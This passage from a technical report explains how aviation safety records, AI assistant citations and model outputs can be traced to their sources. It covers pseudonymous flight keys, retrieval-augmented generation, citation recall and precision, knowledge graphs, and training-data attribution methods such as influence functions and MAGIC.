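The auditor needs to know that four records concern the same flight, but not which flight, so the records can share a pseudonymous key. A gatekeeper trusted by both management and staff assigns flight 482 a random code, such as K7731, and attaches it to the crew report, the recording, the air traffic data and the maintenance entry. The analyst's copies omit the flight number, date and registration, and the gatekeeper stores the table linking codes to flights separately. Anyone with access to the copies can then match the four records by their code.

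The code has to be random or depend on a secret. A digest of the flight number and date, like the digests that identify files, would look meaningless, but anyone with the list of 620 landings could compute all 620 codes in less than a second and find the match.

NASA used a similar link when it released redacted answers from a survey of airline pilots about safety events. Analysts could connect all of an anonymous pilot's numerical answers, which the National Research Council counted among the release's good features in *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). For safety reports, though, a key for each flight protects anonymity better than a key for each pilot. Five reports under one pilot's key would reveal a base, a fleet and a pattern of shifts, which together could identify the pilot even if no single report would.

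With tiered access, most staff in the runway example could see the recommendation and the counts, safety analysts could read reports without names, and only the gatekeeper could open the table. An auditor could then ask the gatekeeper whether each of the 14 flights had a runway change within ten minutes of landing. If the gatekeeper answered that only 13 did, the auditor would learn that claim 1 has a problem without learning any pilot's name.

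She has to trust the gatekeeper's matching, though a second authorised person could repeat a sample of it. The gatekeeper should also log the questions, because a series of individually harmless questions can single out a flight. Someone who asks for the number of unstable approaches in March, and then for the number excluding 14 March, can work out how many there were on 14 March. Refusing to answer when a count is very small prevents much of this, but it also withholds data on rare events, which are often the ones the safety department most needs to understand.

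A table that connects keys to flights can also leak, or a court may demand it. NASA avoids the problem by destroying the originals. That protects reporters better than any promise about access, but nobody can later check the record against what the reporter wrote. I would not expect one choice to suit both kinds of scheme. A national database that anyone can search has good reason to destroy the link, while an airline that may ground aircraft because of a report has good reason to keep it, with restricted access, for as long as the recommendation remains in force.

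The same applies to Flight Safety Foundation's advice to keep original reports next to AI summaries. This takes little effort, and the drone record shows why it is useful. But the original usually contains the details that the summary removed, so not everyone who can open the summary should be able to open the report. The airline could show most readers a de-identified narrative and leave the untouched report with the gatekeeper. If a model de-identified the narrative, the airline should record the model's version too, because the model may have removed "23:10" as an identifying time when it was the evidence that the runway change came late.

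### Shared programmes

Combining data from many airlines, as the FAA does in its Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, repeats these problems on a larger scale. The FAA's *Data Dictionary* for one set of incident data shows how standard names help. Each event has a report number, a standard airport name and a standard city name. The city is the closest place in the same state with a US postal code, so an incident over a lake gets the name of a town on the shore. Two databases that follow this rule will agree on the town, but a trace also needs the location the reporter gave. The times in this table are local, so anyone joining them to flight recordings has to work out the time zone and whether daylight saving time applied. A time such as 01:30 is ambiguous on the autumn night when the clocks go back, because it occurs twice.

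EASA's Data4Safety can run the same algorithm for unstable approaches on every airline's recordings. This applies one definition to every flight, so the airlines' own event codes matter less. However, a dictionary or a common algorithm doesn't record which conversions produced a particular value, and it is harder to tell from outside how well either programme tracks those conversions.

Confidentiality also limits what a participating airline can trace, however good the records are. Suppose a shared programme reports that the airline's rate of unstable approaches at an airport is twice the average. The airline can trace its own rate to its own flights if the programme supplies the definition, the dates and the version of the algorithm. It can't trace the average to individual approaches, because those come from competitors' flights and are confidential. It could still ask how many airlines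 and landings the average covers, and whether someone independent has checked the calculation.

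## Citing the documents behind an AI answer

A crew report can be about the right flight and still not support the sentence that cites it. In the runway example, all five claims have citations, but the assistant chose them itself, and nobody has yet checked each claim against the text it cites. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search fetches passages before the LLM writes the answer. Errors can occur at every step, and most are not visible in the finished answer.

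### From question to cited answer

*A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes one such system in enough detail to follow every step. The assistant answers questions about assessing the risk of drone operations under European rules.

First, a person or a program has to split the documents into passages short enough to search and to fit into a prompt. Immordino and colleagues did this by hand and gave each article and each item of official guidance its own passage. Software does it with less labor. For *STELLA*, a benchmark for searching aerospace documents, Kim (2026) used a program to cut NASA reports into passages of 100 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 75 words. Cutting documents into short passages can separate a rule from its exception. If the airline's manual requires a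 new briefing after a runway change, and the next paragraph exempts parallel runways, the search may find only the rule.

Each passage needs a label that identifies its source document. In *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework*, Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank (2025) describe a database of aviation regulations that they are building at the German Aerospace Center. Each entry will have a unique ID, the document's name, date and file path, the chapter and page, cross-references, and a field that shows whether a person has verified the entry. The paper reports no test results, despite its title.

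Tables and figures are harder to label well. For the drone assistant, an LLM turned each table into a title, a prose explanation, a summary and keywords. A citation to such a passage leads to a machine-written paraphrase, so a reader who wants to check a threshold also needs the original table. The team left out figures because they rarely contain requirements in these rules, but doing the same with an airline's manual would remove its airport charts.

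Next, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system converts the question in the same way and measures how closely the question's vector **q** and a passage's vector **v** point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (**q** · **v**) / (|**q**| |**v**|)

A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. Immordino and colleagues put each passage's title in front of its text twice before the conversion, so that titles count for more. An auditor with only the original passage could not reproduce the search, so the system can also store the combined text.

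The drone assistant then searches twice. The vector search finds passages with a similar meaning to the question, while a keyword search called BM25 favors passages that contain the question's words, especially rare ones. To merge the two lists, the system gives each passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. A passage ranked second on both lists gets 2/62 ≈ 0.0323, which puts it just ahead of a passage ranked first on one and fourth on the other, with 1/61 + 1/64 ≈ 0.0320. Further scoring reorders the ten best passages and may drop the weakest.

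Finally, the LLM receives the passages, best first, up to about 12,000 characters. Its instructions are to answer only from these passages, name the ones it used, and indicate when they are not enough. A person or another program should then compare the answer with the passages.

| Step | What the system should store |
|---|---|
| Splitting | Passage ID, document, edition, page, exact text, and any rewriting by a model |
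| Embedding | The text that the model converted, and the model's version |
| Retrieval | The question as asked and as searched, the version of the index, and the ranked passages with their scores |
| Generation | The full prompt, the LLM's version and settings, and the unedited answer |
| Citation | For each statement, the passage ID and ideally the exact sentence |
| Checking | Who or what checked each statement, the verdict, and any correction |

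The drone assistant stores much of this, including the full prompt, the ordered list of passages and the final citations. Keeping the passages that ranked too low to reach the LLM would also help. If claim 5, about the briefing rule in the manual, turned out to be wrong, the full list would show whether the LLM had failed to use the right paragraph or the search had missed it, in which case a better search would fix the problem.

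The stored settings can also reveal an impossible answer. The drone assistant passes ten passages to the LLM. If the runway assistant had the same limit and treated each crew report as one passage, it could not have read 14 reports, and any count it gave would be a guess or come from somewhere else. RAG works best when a few passages contain the answer, so a count should come from a database query.

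### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement. Recall is stricter than the coverage figure calculated earlier for the runway recommendation, which required only that a claim lead to a suitable kind of record. To measure recall, someone has to read the record and check that it fully supports the claim.

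Suppose the analyst does. All 14 crew reports describe a late runway change, and all 62 events in the FDM log are unstable approaches. As before, those events cannot support the comparison in claim 3. For claim 4, she finds that five crews had most trouble reprogramming the flight management system, six had most trouble losing height and speed in time, and three mention no particular difficulty. The paragraph from the manual supports claim 5.

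| Claim | Fully supported? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Late runway changes in 14 reports | Yes | 14 of 14 |
| 2. 62 unstable approaches | Yes | 62 of 62 |
| 3. More unstable approaches after a late change | No | 0 of 62 |
| 4. Reprogramming was the main difficulty | No | 5 of 14 |
| 5. The manual requires a new briefing | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 3 of 5 | 82 of 153 |

Recall is 60%, compared with 80% for coverage, because claim 4 cites the right kind of record but the records contradict it. Precision is 54%, but this depends heavily on how the analyst treats the FDM events, which make up 124 of the 153 citations, so a vendor's precision figure means little without the counting rule. If she counts each reference to the FDM log as a single citation, precision rises to 21 of 31, or 68%. If she keeps the events separate but decides that they help claim 3, since they supply the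 unstable half of the comparison, it rises to 144 of 153, or 94%.

An assistant can improve one measure while worsening the other. Suppose it cited all 180 crew reports about the airport for claim 1. The claim would still have full support, but only 14 of the 180 citations (8%) would help, and the analyst would have to read all 180 to find those 14.

### A fitting source that the model did not use

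Claim 5 has perfect recall and precision, but its citation could still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what influenced the answer. The instruction to repeat the approach briefing when the runway changes appears in many airline manuals. An LLM trained on such manuals could write claim 5 from memory and then cite the paragraph that fits best, and the finished sentence would look the same as if the LLM had used that paragraph to write it.

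An unfaithful citation does no harm as long as the manual and the model's memory agree. But if the airline changes the rule, for example to exempt parallel runways, the model may keep writing the old rule and cite the new paragraph for it. A reader who has learned to trust the links may not notice. Such a citation also doesn't show an investigator what led to the recommendation.

Wang and colleagues' removal test can detect the problem. Suppose the analyst runs the assistant 20 times with the manual's paragraph and 20 times without it. If claim 5 appears in all 20 runs with the paragraph and in 18 without it, the paragraph had little influence, however well it supports the claim. If the claim appears in only two runs without the paragraph, the paragraph mattered. She needs repeated runs because an LLM's answers vary. She also has to remove every passage that contains the same rule, or the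 assistant could still get the claim from a copy in the training handbook.

Changing a source is often more informative than removing it. For example, a reviewer could edit a test copy of a manual so that it no longer requires a new briefing, then check whether the AI's answer changes. If it doesn't, the model isn't using that part of the manual.

None of the studies of the four aviation systems below reports such a test. Immordino and colleagues came closest. They wrote each test question from a particular passage and recorded whether the answer used or cited it. When they heavily reworded the questions, half of the answers had full support, but only a quarter used the original passage. The other supported answers may have relied on a different passage that also fitted, as the researchers suggest, or partly on the model's memory. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Instructing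 an LLM to use only the supplied text doesn't rule out the use of memory, because the LLM may not follow the instruction.

### What two aviation studies measured

The drone assistant's search did well in a very small test. Immordino and colleagues took five passages and wrote three questions about each: one in the passage's own terms, one with synonyms and one with different phrasing and concepts. The right passage was among the top ten results for 91.7% of questions. The paper gives the total as 15 questions, or five for each wording, but several of the scores are 75%, which is impossible with five questions. All the search results fit a total of 12 questions, four for each wording, which would mean the search found the right passage for 11 of 12.

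The answers were much weaker. The researchers counted an answer as grounded only if the passages and citations supported every sentence. Between 25% and 50% of answers passed, depending on the wording of the question. If there were four questions for each wording, 5 of 12 answers passed overall, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 72%. The results table also doesn't account for every answer, because the grounded, unsupported and incomplete answers add up to only 50% for two wordings and 75% for the third.

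These numbers are too few and too inconsistent to establish how accurate the assistant is, but they do show that a good search doesn't guarantee a grounded answer. When the questions used the regulation's own terms, the search ranked the right passage first every time, but only half of the answers were grounded.

The same researchers tested how stable the output was by having the assistant classify several drone operations ten times each. The category stayed the same about 92% of the time, but the explanations were only 58% similar in wording. This is another reason for an airline to save the text the manager saw. The paper also reports 82% accuracy for the categories, based on five operations. Every individual score should therefore be a multiple of 20%, but the paper gives 66.6% and 80.3%.

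In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) ran a larger but narrower test of whether the words an LLM quotes from a document appear in it. They gave SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion weights, 300 accident narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The model had to list the events, hazards, human factors and other safety concepts in each narrative and copy out the words that supported them.

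Unlike ordinary RAG, this study used retrieval to show the model how to do the task, and all the facts had to come from the new narrative itself. The search fetched the four worked examples, out of a pool of 12, that most resembled that narrative. With retrieved examples, 903 of 1,519 quotations (59.45%) appeared word for word in the narrative, compared with 54.02% with the same four examples every time. The difference is probably real (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.9 percentage points), but even with the better method, about four in ten quotations were inexact. Some may have been fair paraphrases, although the instructions asked for exact copies.

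Software can instantly check whether a quotation appears in its source, so this is a sensible first filter. As Nanyonga and colleagues stress, however, the check cannot show that the quotation supports the claim. For example, a crew report might contain the exact words "the controller changed the runway", but they would not support claim 4, which is about what the crews found difficult.

The model also did poorly at choosing which concepts to extract. With retrieved examples, it listed 1,536 concepts, of which only 855 were among the 3,763 on the reviewers' list. The task was hard for the reviewers too. Before discussing their answers, all three agreed on whether a narrative contained any environmental factor in only 59% of the 232 narratives that could be compared.

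On 35 of the narratives, the larger Qwen3-8B's quotes were exact 75% of the time with retrieved examples, compared with 62% for SmolLM2. The researchers used the first 35 narratives they processed rather than a random sample, and the models differ in more than size.

The drone assistant's LLM, gpt-oss-20B, is also fairly small. An airline may prefer such models because it can run them on its own computers, which keeps crew reports in-house. But neither study measured the citations of a leading commercial model of 2026, which may be much better. The airline would need to run its own test, and checking 200 statements by hand would estimate citation recall to within about seven percentage points.

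### Knowledge graphs and queries that people can read

A knowledge graph stores things and the named relations between them, such as an accident, an aircraft, and a link showing that the aircraft was involved in the accident. An LLM can answer from the graph instead of from passages of text. Whether this improves traceability depends on what the graph keeps from the original records.

In *KEO*, Ai, Karr and colleagues (2025) built graphs from the FAA's records of maintenance-related incidents. Each graph used between 100 and 500 of the 2,748 records, which are one to three sentences long. An LLM read the records and extracted links between causes and effects. To answer a question, the system finds the items in the graph most similar to the question, follows their links to neighbouring items, and keeps the most frequent connections. It then passes the result to an LLM, along with summaries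 of related groups.

The team compared the graph with ordinary RAG, which retrieves text passages, and with an LLM that had no records. Two stronger LLMs scored the answers from 1 to 5. On 83 questions about patterns across the whole data set, the graph scored highest. For example, one judge gave Gemma-3 an average of 4.31 with the graph, 4.12 with text passages and 3.70 without any records. On 50 questions about what to do in a specific case, the graph had no consistent advantage. Phi-4 scored 4.17 with passages, 4.01 without any records and 3.96 with the graph.

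An operator could reasonably conclude that a graph suits questions about trends and text passages suit questions about procedures. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because GPT-4o, the LLM that wrote the trend questions, was also one of the two judges. Neither judge checked citations.

KEO also shows how a graph can break a trace. In one example from the paper, "fuel tank sumps frozen" links to "engine quit" with a weight of 21, and "water in the fuel system" links to it with a weight of 8. The weights count how often each link occurred in the records, but the published format has no place for the record numbers, so a maintenance manager can't use the graph to find and read the 21 cases. Storing the list of record numbers with each link, and calculating the weight from that list, would fix this.

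*Building Trust in the Skies* (Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that holds 68,681 NTSB records from 1990 to 2025. An LLM translates the user's question into Cypher, a query language for graph databases, and the interface displays the query next to the answer. For claim 1 in the runway example, the query would count all reports labelled "runway change" at this airport, dated January to June. Unlike a list of vector similarities, the query lets the analyst read those conditions, notice if the airport is wrong, and run the search again. She will get the same count if she runs the same query on the same version of the database.

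An illustration in the paper shows, perhaps unintentionally, how useful the query can be. A user asks for the top two accidents with Boeing flights at KLAX, the code for Los Angeles International Airport. The system finds two accidents but responds that it can't meet the request because the data lack the location and the manufacturer. The query shown beside the answer appears to restrict the search to Boeing aircraft and KLAX. If so, both accidents met the conditions, but the LLM lacked the information to confirm this because the query returned neither the manufacturer nor the airport code. A user who might give up after reading only the answer would suspect from the query that the system had found the right accidents.

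A readable query can still be wrong. Iyengar and colleagues warn that the LLM may write a valid Cypher query that covers only part of a complicated question. A query that searches for reports with the label "runway change" will also miss any report that the classifier labelled differently.

The paper claims that its system is more accurate and traceable than an LLM alone, and it names three aspects of the system that the team evaluated. It gives no results for any of them, so the claim is untested as far as a reader can tell.

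Another likely problem is that the graph has no links between accidents. It has 205,922 entities and 137,241 relationships. Each relationship can join at most two separate pieces of the graph, so at least 205,922 − 137,241 = 68,681 pieces must remain. That minimum is exactly the number of records. Each accident therefore probably forms its own small cluster, with its own copy of "Boeing" or "Cessna". This would fit a limitation reported in the paper, that its entity-resolution step does not yet merge matching entries in the database. Users could still search for all accidents with "Boeing" in the manufacturer field, but they could not follow links between accidents, which is the main reason to build a graph.

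The links may also be wrong if an LLM extracted them. In Nanyonga and colleagues' study, SmolLM2 also had to state which concepts contributed to or resulted in others. In its best setting, 255 of the 281 relations it proposed were wrong. Nanyonga and colleagues contrast this result with that of a system by Xiang and colleagues, which built a graph from 343 NTSB reports. In a check of 50 reports, 98% or more of that system's relations agreed with the source text. The two results are not directly comparable, because the check covered only the relations the system had extracted and did not count those it had missed. A missing relation is harder to find in a trace than a wrong one, because there is no link to check.

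### Outdated, missed and mistaken sources

An assistant can cite a real passage, quote it exactly and use it faithfully, but still mislead the reader if the passage comes from an outdated manual. Under its instructions, the drone assistant's LLM must treat the supplied text as authoritative and must not correct or update it. This is a sensible way to guard against invented content, but the assistant will pass on an expired rule if the search supplies one.

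Keeping both editions in the index can make matters worse. To avoid filling the prompt with near-copies, the drone assistant's vector search scores each further passage by this formula:

0.6 × similarity to the question − 0.4 × similarity to the closest passage already chosen

Suppose the old briefing rule has a similarity of 0.82 to the question and the new one 0.81, and the two have a similarity of 0.98 to each other. The search picks the old rule first. The new rule then scores 0.6 × 0.81 − 0.4 × 0.98 ≈ 0.09. A barely relevant passage, with similarities of 0.55 to the question and 0.40 to the old rule, scores 0.17 and ranks above the new rule. The keyword search might still find the new rule, but it isn't a reliable safeguard.

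It would be safer for the airline to record when each edition took effect and when it expired, and to filter by date before the search begins. It shouldn't delete old editions, because although the current manual covers what crews should brief next month, checking whether a crew followed the rules in February requires the edition that applied then. The database at the German Aerospace Center stores a date for each document, which helps, but a publication date alone does not show whether a later edition has replaced the document.

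Missed documents are harder to detect because there is no citation to check. In the drone test, the search failed on one of the heavily reworded questions, and looking through the rest of the top ten results did not help. When the search returned weak or scattered passages, the assistant tended to write plausible answers that left out conditions, exceptions or thresholds.

Searches often miss relevant reports because the wording differs. A search for "late runway change" may miss a report in which the crew wrote "they gave us the left one at ten miles". Kim's benchmark, which covers about 2.4 million passages from NASA reports, tests this with questions that contain the exact technical term and questions that only describe it. Of the seven embedding models Kim tested, the large ones built on LLM-style designs were best at matching meaning, but keyword search remained highly competitive where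 exact terms mattered. An aviation system therefore has good reason to use both kinds of search, as the drone assistant does. However, an LLM wrote Kim's questions from chosen passages, so the benchmark tests whether a search finds a known passage, not whether it finds every report a safety analyst would need.

The analyst can adapt that method. She could pick 30 reports she knows describe late runway changes, ask about them in different words, and count how many the search returns. If it returns 24, the assistant is probably missing about a fifth of such reports, and "14 reports" should become "at least 14 reports".

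The source may also be wrong, like the captain's mistaken report about when the controller changed the runway. A person copying a table into a database can misread it, and so can the LLM that turns tables into prose. Stoppa and colleagues plan to record each entry's verification status and the name of whoever gave feedback. They acknowledge that checking all aviation regulation by hand would be extremely laborious, so they are trying random spot checks. Until that work is done, an assistant could at least display "not yet verified" beside a citation.

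Published research on aviation AI needs the same care. Iyengar and colleagues write that even LLMs adapted to a specialized field invent facts in 15–25% of their answers to technical questions. That range would be alarming if correct, and other papers may well repeat it. Iyengar and colleagues attribute it to a 2024 article by Miller and Zhao in the journal *Safety Science*, and give a volume and article number. It is unconfirmed whether that article exists, and their paper doesn't explain how the errors were counted, so the range is not usable as evidence.

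Another entry in the same reference list is a reason for caution. Iyengar and colleagues credit Graph RAG, the general method of answering from a knowledge graph, to Darren Edge and two co-authors. Ai and colleagues credit it to Edge and nine others, under a different title and preprint number. Iyengar and colleagues also acknowledge help from AI research and writing tools, and say that they reviewed all the content. None of this shows that the article by Miller and Zhao doesn't exist. But readers can easily mistake a detailed reference for a checked one, so they should confirm that a cited document exists before judging whether it supports the claim.

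## Tracing an output to the data a model was trained on

When an LLM cites the current manual but writes the rule from memory, the rule comes from its training data. The text classifier's labels for crew reports also depend on the data it was trained on. Training-data attribution estimates which training records influenced a given output. A record influenced the output if the output would have been different had the developers trained the model without that record.

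### Removing one record

In the simplest case, the whole model is an average. Suppose an airline has recorded the lives of 50 components of one type. Their mean life is 300 hours, and one of them lasted 790. The model forecasts that the next component will last 300 hours. Without the 790-hour record, the forecast changes by

(300 − 790) / 49 = −10 hours

and becomes 290.

The effect of a ten-hour difference depends on how the airline uses the forecast. If it replaces components at 80% of their mean life, the replacement moves from 240 hours to 232. If it then rounds to the nearest 50-hour maintenance check, both figures become 250. A record can therefore change a model's output without changing the recommendation.

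Removing one record at a time gives misleading results when records duplicate each other. Suppose the classifier's training set contains ten copies of one crew report, which reached the airline through several databases. No other training report uses the words "gave us the left one" for a runway change. A new report with that phrase scores 0.80, above the threshold of 0.6, so the classifier labels it "runway change". If the analyst retrains without one of the copies, the score is 0.79, and she concludes that no copy matters. If she retrains without all ten, the score falls to 0.35 and the new report loses the label. Adding up the ten separate effects doesn't reveal this, because they total only 0.10, while the actual drop is 0.45.

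*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a similar case with four groups of training records. The output appears if the training data includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any single group, or groups 1 and 3 together, doesn't change the output, but removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates it. Because all four groups have equivalent roles, individual scores would rate them equally and could not show which pairs eliminate the output when removed.

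Testing every possible combination of records would be the complete solution, but Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson*, which describes an open-source attribution library, that this is infeasible even for tiny datasets. Fifty component lives have more than 10¹⁵ combinations. In practice, someone has to decide which records belong together, such as those that describe the same event.

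### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record without retraining the model. They calculate what would happen if the record counted very slightly less, then assume that the effect grows in proportion until the record counts for nothing. The usual formula is

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

- L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example.
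- ∇L(test) is the gradient of the loss on the output under investigation. It lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased.
- ∇L(train) is the same list for the training record.
- ᵀ (transpose) turns the first list from a column into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- H is the Hessian, a square table that describes how the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the record's pull on the weights into the distance they would move.

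We can check the estimate with the component lives. The model's only weight is its forecast, 300 hours. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the forecast minus the actual life, and H is 1. The gradient for the 790-hour record is −490. Suppose the analyst wants to explain a bad forecast for a component that lasted 200 hours, where the gradient is 100. The influence of the 790-hour record on the loss for this component is −(100 × 1 × −490) = 49,000. It is positive, so giving the record more weight makes this forecast worse. Removing the record, one of 50, takes away a fiftieth of the total weight, so the estimated change in the loss is −49,000/50 = −980. The true change is −950, from 5,000 to 4,050.

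Some tools reverse the sign of the score. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) omits the minus sign, so a positive score marks a record whose removal would increase the loss. An analyst who confused the two conventions would mistake records that lowered the loss for records that raised it.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that the formula gives near-perfect estimates for two simple statistical models, linear and logistic regression. It is much harder to apply to LLMs because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a small LLM with 1.7 billion weights, the Hessian has nearly 3 × 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it far too large to calculate and invert.

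Researchers therefore use approximations. The crudest, gradient similarity, ignores the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. TrackStar compresses the gradients and uses them to approximate the Hessian. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate the Hessian for each layer of the network using much smaller tables.

Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the formula also assumes training has reached a true minimum, where any change to the weights would increase the loss. Developers rarely train neural networks that far, and the standard mathematical fixes shift the estimate away from the effect of removing a record.

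Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids the Hessian by working backwards through every update in the training run to calculate how the final output responds to the weight given to each record. It still assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in weight, but it calculates the influence itself without approximation.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

To test an estimate of how training data affected an output, researchers have to retrain the model. Retraining on identical data usually gives a slightly different model, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found that for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, this randomness caused 3.43 times as much variance in the output as changing the training data did. For GPT-2,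 an early LLM, the ratio was 0.39. If an output changes after a model is retrained on different data, the change may therefore be due to randomness.

To measure the effect of a training example, researchers can average over many runs, which gives an answer for the training procedure in general, or fix all sources of randomness, which gives an answer for one particular model. An investigator usually wants the second answer. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) shows what this requires for a single example during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training an LLM. Two runs have to be identical except for one row in one batch of data. The researchers compared digests of the weights to confirm that they matched exactly until the runs diverged. Each further example would need another full run.

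Most tests instead remove random parts of the training data and retrain the model. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the retrained models' outputs, where 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. The table combines results from Ilyas and Engstrom, Quirke and colleagues, and Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*.

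| Test | Model | MAGIC | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, about 2 billion weights, fine-tuned | 0.97 | No better than guessing |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2, about 125 million weights, fine-tuned | 0.98 | SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26, TrackStar 0.18 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2 style, 92 million weights, fine-tuned | 0.995 | 0.39 with a tenth of the runs |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, 10 million weights, full training | 0.91 | 0.34 with a tenth of the runs |

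Like MAGIC, SOURCE follows the training run, but it approximates the run from a few saved checkpoints. Randomness does not seem to be the main reason for the low scores of the methods that need less computation. If the ratio of 0.39 also applied to Quirke and colleagues' test, Vary and colleagues' proposed correction would raise EK-FAC's score only from 0.26 to about 0.30.

MAGIC is accurate, but tracing each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For ResNet-9 this took 15 minutes on one high-end processor (GPU), so 500 outputs would take about five days. EK-FAC takes at least 20 times as long for a single output, but the total time barely rises with the number of outputs. Chen and colleagues reduced MAGIC's computation by tracing combinations of outputs together, but as the table shows, MAGIC lost much of its accuracy when they used one run for every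 ten outputs.

The high scores for language models also apply only to fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers adapt an existing model with a much smaller dataset. In the largest of these retraining checks, Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a model with 7 billion weights, which they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly related to a biosecurity test. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC rated most influential increased the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. This is good evidence that the tokens mattered as a group, but it does not establish that the highest-rated token mattered most, which is closer to what an investigator would ask.

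The effect of removing more data can also be harder to predict. When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of ResNet-9's training data instead of 1%, MAGIC's score fell from 0.91 to 0.78, though it did not fall for their language model.

Other tests measure whether a method can find known source documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the fine-tuning documents. When each fact appeared in only one document, a method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC recovered 70%. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK recovered less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. An airline's training data would contain plenty of such repetition, since every manual and training handbook states the same few rules.

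Yu and colleagues found that the methods average their scores over a whole document, although only a few of its words express the fact. This is a slightly different problem from that of the ten copies. Changing the loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The main set of experiments took about 2,400 GPU-hours, or 100 days on a single GPU. Yu and colleagues still advise caution in real-world use.

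Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-style models, leaving every sentence that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern out of one model's training data. The examples with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. An analyst who traced claim 5, the briefing rule, could read 500 documents without finding one that states it. The method might still have identified the right documents, because a model can learn a rule from indirect evidence.

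### Finding matching text

Looking for training documents that contain the same words as the output is much easier. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that does this across trillions of training tokens. It uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. Software can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the index left to search, which takes only about 40 steps for a trillion positions. The tool picks out the longest passages of the output that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them.

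A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the output. If the briefing rule appears in 300 manuals, removing any one of them probably wouldn't change the sentence the model writes. The model might also have learned the rule from a paraphrase that the tool can't match. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes influence from shared wording. It tests its method by retraining models without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked samples, though for only four outputs.

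Small edits also break exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match. De-identified safety reports would cause the same problem. If the training data contains a report with the real airport name and the output has "ZZZ" instead, the match stops there.

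Methods that go beyond exact matching also do worse when wording changes. In *DataDignity* (2026), the best method placed the right source document among its top ten for 77% of plainly worded queries, averaged over nine LLMs, but for only 44% when the researchers had obscured the wording.

### What works for smaller models

Many models for maintenance and flight data are small enough to retrain in seconds or minutes, so an operator can remove a record, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Suppose a failure predictor was trained on 20,000 component records and takes ten seconds to retrain. Testing every record separately would take about 56 hours on one computer, but testing only the 50 that an engineer suspects would take about eight minutes.

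To measure a record's effect by retraining without it, the airline has to be able to repeat the original training run. It needs the original code, settings, random seed and exact version of the dataset, with a permanent ID for each record. If someone has since corrected a removal date, retraining will mix the effect of that correction with the effect of the missing record. The airline should therefore retrain on the full dataset first and confirm that it gets the original output. It can then retrain with the record's weight set to zero, as Chen and colleagues did. Unlike deleting the record, this leaves the rest of the run unchanged.

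If the airline can't control the randomness in training, it has to average the results of many runs. Suppose a pump's risk score has a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, and the average falls from 0.72 to 0.70 when a certain record is removed from the training data. With ten runs for each version of the dataset, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013, so the drop could easily be chance. With 40 runs each, it is about 0.007, and the drop would be convincing. The airline should also try removing groups of records, such as all reports of one event or all labels from one analyst, to catch the problem of the ten copies.

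An engineer may prefer to see similar past cases. For a hydraulic pump with rising vibration, software could find the five earlier pumps with the most similar readings and show that three had cracks. A nearest-neighbour model calculates its forecast from those cases, so the list also explains where the forecast came from. With any other type of model, the cases are only comparisons, and the model might have given the same warning without them. Yu and colleagues tried ranking an LLM's training documents by how similar they were to the query in the model's internal calculations, but the method was poor at finding the true sources in every setting they tested.

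Feature attribution identifies the inputs, not the training records, that account for an output. Suppose a simple model forecasts a pump's remaining life in hours as

300 − 40 × (excess vibration) − 5 × (excess temperature)

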